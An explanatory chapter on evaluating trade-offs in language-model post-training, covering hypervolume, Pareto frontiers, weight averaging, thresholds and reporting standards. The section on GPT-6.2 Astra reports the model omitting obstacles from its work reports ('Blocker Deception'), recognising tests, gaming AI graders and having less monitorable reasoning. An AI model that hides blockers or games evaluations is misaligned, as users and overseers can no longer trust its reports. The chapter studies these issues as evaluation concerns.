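Two training methods may each produce a frontier, one better where safety is high and the other where accuracy is high. Hypervolume reduces each frontier to a single number. With two traits, it is the area, measured from a chosen reference point, containing every pair of scores that at least one model matches or beats on both traits. With three traits it is a volume, and the definition extends to any number of traits.

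For the safety tax models and a reference point of zero on both traits, the area consists of four rectangles:

32.49 × 99.2 + 8.27 × 83.3 + 15.55 × 69.2 + 7.09 × 39.6 ≈ 5,269

The highest possible area is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Removing the original chat model would reduce the total by 117, so that model contributes to the hypervolume even though no weighted sum selects it.

The reference point affects how much each model adds to the hypervolume. With the reference point at zero on both traits, the short-refusal model adds 517. If the developer regards any score below 30 as useless and moves the reference point to 30 on both traits, that model adds only 40, less than the chat model's 117. A method whose frontier dominates a rival's everywhere has a larger hypervolume whatever the reference point, but when the frontiers cross, the reference point can determine which method has the larger hypervolume.

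Hypervolume also never falls when a method adds another model, so a method that produces twenty models has an advantage over one that produces five. Noise makes this worse, because a lucky test score can extend the frontier, while an unlucky one is usually left off it. Fair comparisons need the same number of models, the same training budget and a range of values from repeated tests. In the summarisation experiment, hypervolume was 4.03 for SURF and 3.76 for evenly spaced weights, but each varied by more than 0.3 between batches, so the improvement in spacing is clearer than the improvement in quality.

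### Many trade-offs from a few training runs

Training a separate model for each weight is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one model per reward and averaging their weights afterwards:

new weights = (1 − λ) × weights of model 1 + λ × weights of model 2

Both models start from the same fine-tuned model. The developer can try any λ between 0 and 1 without further training. The method relies on the averaged model earning at least the corresponding average of the two models' rewards, which is what the developer would get by sending requests to the two models at random in the same proportions. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, but it is more likely when both models have stayed close to their shared starting point.

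Rame and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-7b, using LoRA and reinforcement learning. For summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The averaged models, which required only two training runs, formed a frontier above the straight line between the two trained models and close to the one from many separate runs with weighted rewards. They measured hypervolume as the area between the frontier and an ideal point, so lower was better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and separate runs scored 0.340; on Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

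Averaging did much worse in the later test on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its hypervolume was 0.75, compared with 3.76 for separate runs (higher was better in this test). Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model and limited training may be responsible. A developer should therefore train at least one model with an intermediate weight, to check whether the averaged models come close to it.

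Tangent-space fine-tuning tries to make such combinations more predictable. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and Δ for a small change, the model's output is approximately

output with θ₀ + Δ ≈ output with θ₀ + J × Δ

where J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If this approximation were exact, the effects of two changes would simply add up. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran DPO on the approximation itself, so that training learned one change for helpfulness and another for verbosity. The developer then adds the two changes to the model in any proportion.

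The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 6,000 preference pairs for each trait. A reward model scored answers to 100 prompts. Across most of the frontier, the tangent-space versions were more helpful than combinations of ordinary DPO models at the same or lower verbosity. They also changed more smoothly when the verbosity change was multiplied by up to five, while some ordinary combinations lost much of their helpfulness. Tangent-space training took about 3.5 hours per trait, compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO.

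Erdogan also reports that the method dominated a model trained on both datasets together. That baseline was tested at three learning rates but with only one mixture of data, so the comparison doesn't show what other mixtures could achieve. The experiment also used a small model and only 100 prompts, so it's unclear whether the advantage would hold for larger models.

Pareto multi-objective alignment (PAMA) adjusts the balance between rewards during a single run. Reinforcement learning usually works with an answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) calculate a separate advantage for each reward, set negative ones to zero, and find the weighted average closest to zero. Since no negative values remain, this is the smallest advantage. An answer with advantages of 0.8 for humour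 and 0.3 for length counts as 0.3, and one that is funnier but shorter than expected counts as zero. Training therefore strengthens only answers that do better than expected on both.

PAMA's calculation takes little compute because it combines a few advantage values instead of comparing gradients with billions of entries. Researchers He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) to be funny at length, and LLaMA-2 (7 billion) to give long, harmless answers. PAMA generally finished with higher rewards than training on a fixed weighted sum.

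Where PAMA scores higher than the baseline on both rewards, its advantage comes from more effective training, not from a limit of weighted sums. Such a model also has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights, so the baseline had failed to maximise its own objective (leaving aside the drift penalty). PAMA's training is only guaranteed to approach a point where no small change to the model's parameters improves every reward at once, though a larger change still might. Each run produces one balanced model, so PAMA can add a good point to a frontier but doesn't map the whole frontier.

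### A frontier drawn from checkpoints

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, used saved checkpoints to map a trade-off between changing one value and disturbing others. They asked models to judge actions in everyday scenarios and scored the answers for ten values, such as security, tradition and power, from a standard psychological theory. They defined the gain as the intended change in the target value, and the tax as how strongly the changes in different values rise and fall together across scenarios.

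In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give less support to power, using SFT in one run and DPO in another, and tested six checkpoints from each. These are the checkpoints they marked as undominated within each method, where a higher gain and a lower tax are better:

| Method and training step | Gain | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 |
| DPO, 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| DPO, 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
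| SFT, 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| SFT, 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 |

The last DPO checkpoint, at step 348, had a lower gain (0.109) and a higher tax (0.158) than the one at step 120. A developer who kept only the final model would have missed two better ones. With half the training, the checkpoint at step 120 also had almost the same gain as the one at step 240.

Pooling the two methods' checkpoints removes the first DPO checkpoint from the frontier, because SFT at step 120 has a higher gain and a lower tax. SFT at step 280 stays on the frontier because it has the lowest tax, even though it moved the target value slightly in the wrong direction. Since a model can be on the frontier with little or no gain, it is useful to also require a minimum gain.

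The paper states in its text that SFT achieved higher gains at a modest tax, but in its table the highest gain is 0.029 for SFT and 0.125 for DPO. The tax is also hard to interpret. It counts all joint movement, including changes a developer would welcome. The formula as printed includes each value's correlation with itself, which would make every tax at least 1. If the reported figures leave those correlations out, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between two values. Differences of 0.005 between checkpoints are probably noise, because the tax had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in the study's prompting experiments.

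### Observed and attainable frontiers

All these maps show observed frontiers, and the attainable ones may lie beyond them. Rame and colleagues note that the true frontier is unknown in real applications because better data, algorithms or starting models could improve every point, so they define it relative to a fixed training procedure.

For the safety tax, the attainable frontier almost certainly lies beyond the four original points. When Xie and colleagues rewrote the short refusals in the model's own words, they avoided more than half of the loss in reasoning accuracy. They used different tests, so their models can't be plotted on the same graph.

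Combining the weights of two existing models sometimes produces a better one. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this with pretrained models and their post-trained versions. Post-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.1% on GPQA with an expected calibration error of 0.320. A combination with 70% of the weight on the post-trained version scored 33.0% with an error of 0.065, so it dominated the post-trained model. The accuracy gain is small enough to be partly luck, but the calibration improvement is too large for that.

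A combination that dominates on accuracy and calibration may still be a poor replacement for the post-trained model, because other traits can get worse. As the combinations of Gemma 3 models moved towards the pretrained version, they became better calibrated but worse at following instructions, and they produced more toxic output in the team's safety tests.

Researchers can estimate the attainable frontier between reward and drift from the starting model without training any models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward a model can achieve for a given amount of drift. Using the RLHF formula given earlier, researchers can estimate this maximum by sampling answers from the starting model and averaging their rewards, with each answer weighted by exp(reward / β).

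Suppose we sample ten answers to the worried parent. Three agree and get a reward of 1, and the other seven get 0. With β at 0.5, each agreeable answer has a weight of exp(2) = 7.39 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The weighted average reward is 22.2 / 29.2 = 0.76, the same as for the perfectly trained model in the earlier example. This is a rise of 0.46 for a drift of 0.45. With β at 2, the reward rises by 0.11 for a drift of 0.03. Each value of β gives one point, and together the points trace the whole frontier.

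The team also proved an exact formula for the gain:

gain in reward = β × ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) )

The first term is the usual drift, and the second measures the same difference starting from the other model. In the example, the two terms are 0.45 and 0.47, and their average is 0.46.

The experiments covered summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and safety with Zephyr-7B. The team drew 10,000 answers per prompt, though about 1,000 were usually enough. The team then compared the limit with real methods. Best-of-N, which writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit at every level of drift. Three training methods, DPO, GRPO and PPO (another reinforcement-learning algorithm), stayed well below the limit, even after an extensive search for good settings.

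A developer who compared only those three methods could mistake their frontier for the best possible trade-off between reward and drift. Best-of-N shows that better trade-offs exist, but it needed almost 10,000 answers per request to approach the limit at high drift, which is far too much computation for ordinary use. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DPO, which is trained without the reward model used to score it.

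The limit applies to one starting model, one reward and one measure of drift. Estimates become less reliable at high drift, where a few rare, high-scoring answers dominate the weighted average. Drift is also only a rough guide to lost abilities, since a small change might ruin a model's arithmetic while a large one might affect only its tone. To plot the frontier with accuracy or calibration instead of drift, a developer still has to test for them directly.

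## What single scores hide and what frontiers leave undecided

A developer who has mapped a trade-off still has to pick a model, and the usual shortcut is to combine the traits into one score. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. Post-training can raise one trait while lowering another.
2. A weighted sum fixes how much of one trait makes up for a loss of the other.
3. Users need different exchange rates.
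4. A weighted sum therefore makes a choice for users, and someone who sees only the total can't tell what the choice was.

The argument is mostly sound, but it applies to fewer comparisons than it seems to. It is also a stronger argument against publishing a total score by itself than against calculating one.

### Testing the argument

Traits sometimes move in opposite directions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, its main model of September 2026, was much less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor for signs of misbehaviour. The weights given to each trait can affect the choice between two models only when neither dominates the other. If one does, it has the higher total whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive.

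Every weighted sum sets an exchange rate between traits. If warmth has a weight of 0.25 and accuracy 0.75, one point of accuracy counts as much as three points of warmth. A plain average also sets an exchange rate, which depends on how many tests cover each trait. With nine programming tests and one honesty test, a 1-point gain on every programming test cancels a 9-point loss on the honesty test.

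Other formulas let the rate vary with the scores, though the developer still sets it by choosing the formula. OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so for an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, a small gain in safety is worth 1.8 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. If both scores are equal, the two gains are worth the same.

A nurse checking a dose has little use for warmth that reduces accuracy, while someone who wants company after a funeral may accept a few more factual errors. But users who weigh the two traits differently may still prefer the same model. In the earlier invented example, model A scored 40 for warmth and 80 for accuracy, and model B scored 70 for both. B has the higher total whenever the weight on warmth is above 0.25, so a user who gives warmth a weight of 0.3 and one who gives it 0.9 should both choose B.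 A developer can check whether such differences affect the choice of model by finding which model has the higher total at every weight its users might plausibly hold.

When a developer publishes only a total score, readers can't see the choice it made in weighting the traits. Anyone who has the separate scores can recalculate the total with other weights.

### What an average could hide about GPT-6.2 Astra

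OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under a separate heading, "Blocker Deception".

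Suppose a manager asks the model to add up a year's expenses. The model can't open the file for March, so it adds up the other eleven months and reports a total without mentioning that March is missing. The total looks complete, so the manager has no reason to check it.

OpenAI reported these results separately. An average could have hidden them, because an alignment assessment now contains many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about a dozen separate headings for them, covering matters such as obeying warnings and admitting that a search tool is broken. Here is what could happen with twelve equally weighted tests and invented changes in score:

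| Test | Change |
|---|---|
| Conduct in workplace tasks | +12 |
| Reporting obstacles, test 1 | −5 |
| Reporting obstacles, test 2 | −7 |
| Nine other tests | 0 |
| Average of all twelve | 0 |

An average score can stay the same when a model's conduct improves but its reports become less complete. A company that leaves the model to work unsupervised would want to know about both changes.

Without a matched control, the separate scores don't show what caused the changes. The gain in workplace conduct is also uncertain, because some of it may be limited to tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's finding that the new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. The card also reports that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

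### The case for a single score

Training needs a single objective because each update moves the weights in one direction. When the gradients for two traits conflict, something has to determine how much each trait counts. If the developer doesn't choose this trade-off, the mixture of training data or the order of the training stages will set it by accident. Writing it as an explicit formula at least lets colleagues criticise it.

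Developers must also choose one model to release, but a frontier doesn't rank the models on it. Some of those models may be useless. For example, a program that refuses every request would have a perfect safety score, so only another model with a perfect safety score could dominate it.

Choosing the score before testing also guards against wishful thinking. Suppose a new model is no better or worse than the old one, and has an even chance of scoring higher on each of twelve independent tests. Its chance of scoring higher on at least one is 1 − 0.5¹² = 99.98%. A team that looks at the results first can nearly always find a trait on which its new model wins, then think of reasons why that trait matters most.

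An average is also more precise than the individual scores. If each of the twelve scores has a margin of error of 6 points and the errors are independent, the margin for the average is 6 / √12, or about 1.7 points. So a small improvement across many tests may be visible only in the average.

These are strong reasons to have a rule that produces one answer. The rule doesn't have to be a weighted sum, which can't select a model where the frontier curves inward. The developer can also publish the separate scores alongside the rule's result.

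### Minimum thresholds

One middle course is to set a minimum for each trait that matters greatly, discard the models that fall short, and choose the best of the rest on one remaining trait. Consider three invented versions of an office assistant:

| Version | Tasks completed | Obstacles reported | Safe answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 78 | 97 | 89.0 |
| Q | 78 | 92 | 94 | 88.0 |
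| R | 81 | 91 | 93 | 88.3 |

None of the three dominates another, and P has the highest average. If the developer requires at least 90 for reporting obstacles and 92 for safe answers, P fails because it leaves obstacles out of more than a fifth of its reports, and its ability to complete tasks can't make up for that. Of the two that pass, R completes more tasks, so the developer releases R.

Thresholds also imply exchange rates between traits, but extreme ones. No gain elsewhere can make up for a score below the minimum, and improvement beyond the minimum counts for nothing. The choice can therefore depend on where the developer sets the minimum. For example, raising it from 90 to 92 for reporting obstacles would lead the developer to choose Q.

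Noise matters most when a score is close to the minimum. If R's score of 91 comes from 200 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 87 to 95, so R's true score may be below 90. If the score stayed at 91, the developer would need more than 3,000 tasks to put the whole interval above 90. If no version passes, the developer has to train another or openly lower the standard, whereas a weighted sum always produces a winner, even when every version is unacceptable.

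OpenAI sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that reaches one gets extra precautions. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the company judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, had both reached its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry, but only Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement. Averaging the three areas would hide where the two models differ, and could make a model with one very dangerous ability look moderately safe.

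### How frontiers mislead

Noise can create a frontier where there is no trade-off. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model that all have the same true accuracy, 70%, and the same true warmth. On a 200-question test, chance gives the accuracy scores a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the best of the twenty will score about 76% on average. If the errors in the warmth scores are independent, three or four versions will typically appear undominated, meaning that no other version scores higher on both traits. Among these, the versions with higher warmth scores have lower accuracy scores, as they would if increasing warmth really reduced accuracy. If they were retested on new questions, their scores would move back towards the same point.

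The usual error bars on the best version don't account for this, because they are calculated as if it were the only version tested. Saving half of the questions for a final test, as in the mapping procedure, corrects for it.

Model judges can distort a frontier in ways that more questions won't fix. If a judge scores long answers higher on both helpfulness and honesty, a wordier model can seem to dominate a better one. Adding more judges with the same bias only makes the mistake look more certain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a judge with poorly calibrated confidence also biases rankings and win rates. Having people check a sample of the verdicts helps, especially if the sample includes models trained to score well with a similar judge. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI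 grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

A frontier also leaves out whatever nobody measured. Two models with the same warmth and accuracy look identical on a plot of those two traits, even if one is much better calibrated. The warm models that kept their scores on standard benchmarks would have seemed to gain warmth without any loss on a plot that omitted free-text answers.

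The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra provides a commercial example. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology publication, gives results from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests of ability into one index:

| Model | Index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

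None of the three models dominates another on ability and cost, but that comparison leaves out how easy a model is to work with. Astra looks attractive on those two measures, since it scores only 3 points lower than Fable at about 15% of the cost. But early testers called it unstable and hard to communicate with, and within minutes of its release one entrepreneur called it basically unusable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had more work to do "on making the models nice to work with".

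### Why more traits leave fewer models dominated

Adding traits repairs some omissions but makes the frontier less selective. Suppose 100 models have independent random scores on two traits. Rank them from best to worst on one trait. The model in place k is undominated only if it beats all k − 1 models above it on the other trait, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of undominated models is therefore

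1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

With three traits, the model ranked k-th on the first is on the frontier if no higher-ranked model beats it on both of the others. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of the first k models are undominated on those two traits, so the probability that the k-th model is on the frontier is that sum divided by k. Adding these probabilities for all 100 models gives an average of about 14.3 models on the frontier. With enough traits, nearly every model is on the frontier, and a developer learns little from finding one there.

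A real model's scores on different abilities are rarely independent. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too, so one model can beat another on many abilities at once. The size of a real frontier is therefore a rough measure of how much traits conflict.

### Finding a frontier from human votes

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) studies how to find the frontier among many models without wasting human effort. In the tests it considers, a person picks the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and each vote counts towards one skill, such as mathematics. Asking for the same number of votes on every pair of models is wasteful because some models are obviously worse than others.

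Their procedure, VB-EGE, gives each model a win rate for each skill, meaning its average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. It then works in rounds:

1. Collect votes on every undecided model and every skill, drawing the opponents at random.
2. Estimate the win rates, and identify which undecided models another one beats on every skill.
3. Calculate how clear each model's status is. For a dominated model, take each rival's smallest lead over it on any skill, and use the largest of these figures. A similar calculation for an undominated model measures how safely it is separated from the others.
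4. If the clearest case exceeds a cut-off, accept that model onto the frontier or reject it. Repeat this with the remaining models until no case is clear enough, then start another round.

Suppose one model wins 75% of its mathematics comparisons, 70% for code and 68% for instruction following, while another wins 40%, 35% and 38%. The first model leads by 35, 35 and 30 points, so the weaker model's margin is at least 30. With the standard settings, the cut-off is about 25 points in the third round and half that in the fourth, so the procedure can reject the weaker model in round three. Each later round roughly quadruples the total votes on an undecided model, so most of the votes go to close cases.

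Shan and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct frontier with at least a chosen probability, set at 95% in the main experiments. They assume that the chance of winning depends on the difference between two hidden scores, through the same function σ that reward models use, and that no case is an exact tie.

They tested the method on votes from three public collections. The last column, calculated from the random-score argument above, gives the number of undominated models to expect if the skills were unrelated:

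| Collection | Skills | Models | Undominated | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (general chat) | 5 | 35 | 3 | 22 |
| Search Arena | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| VisionArena (images) | 8 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

In a separate comparison on only code, mathematics and instruction following, the method also found three undominated models in the Arena data. It identified the correct frontier in all 100 repetitions on each collection. A version that kept collecting votes on models whose status was already settled needed 4 to 17 times as many votes.

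These frontiers are much smaller than they would be if the skills were unrelated, at least for general chat and images. This is evidence that the skills mostly rise together, which helps explain why a single ranking is often a reasonable guide. But it isn't evidence that warmth and accuracy rise together, because every score in these collections comes from users' preferences on some kind of task, and a model that flatters people could win votes on every kind.

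Shan and colleagues also define dominance more strictly than usual. They discard a model only if another beats it on every skill, so a tie on one skill is enough to keep it. Someone who cares only about that skill would have no reason to reject the model.

In these experiments, the 95% guarantee covers only the frontier in the recorded votes. The team drew repeatedly from those votes instead of collecting new ones, left out ties and cases where both answers were bad, and treated the frontier in the full record as the truth. If all 35 Arena models were still undecided at the end of the third round, the procedure would have used about 263,000 draws, although the record contains only 73,135 comparisons. The experiments show that the method can recover the recorded frontier efficiently, but another set of voters might produce a different one.

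### A reporting standard

A report on post-training should let readers apply their own exchange rates and judge whether a loss was avoidable. That takes five things:

1. **Every trait tested.** Give the separate scores before and after training, including those that didn't change, and the weights behind any total. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result should have a calibration score beside it, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw in the method.
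2. **A matched control.** Give its scores on the same tests.
3. **The range of settings tried.** List the learning rates, data mixtures, reward weights and checkpoints, including those the developer rejected. Readers can then see how thorough the search was and how much luck may have helped the winner.
4. **Uncertainty.** Give the number of test items, the number of repeated training runs and the resulting intervals. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the GPT-6 Astra system card omitted even the number of items in a test of hallucination. The article also notes that OpenAI had revised the model's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the margin of error would be about 3 points.
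5. **Results under emotional and adversarial prompts.** Report these separately from results on plain questions. In the warmth experiments, Llama-8B's error rate rose by 0.2 points on plain questions and by 13.0 when users expressed sadness. If one test question in twenty had included a sad remark, the combined rise would have been only 0.8 points.
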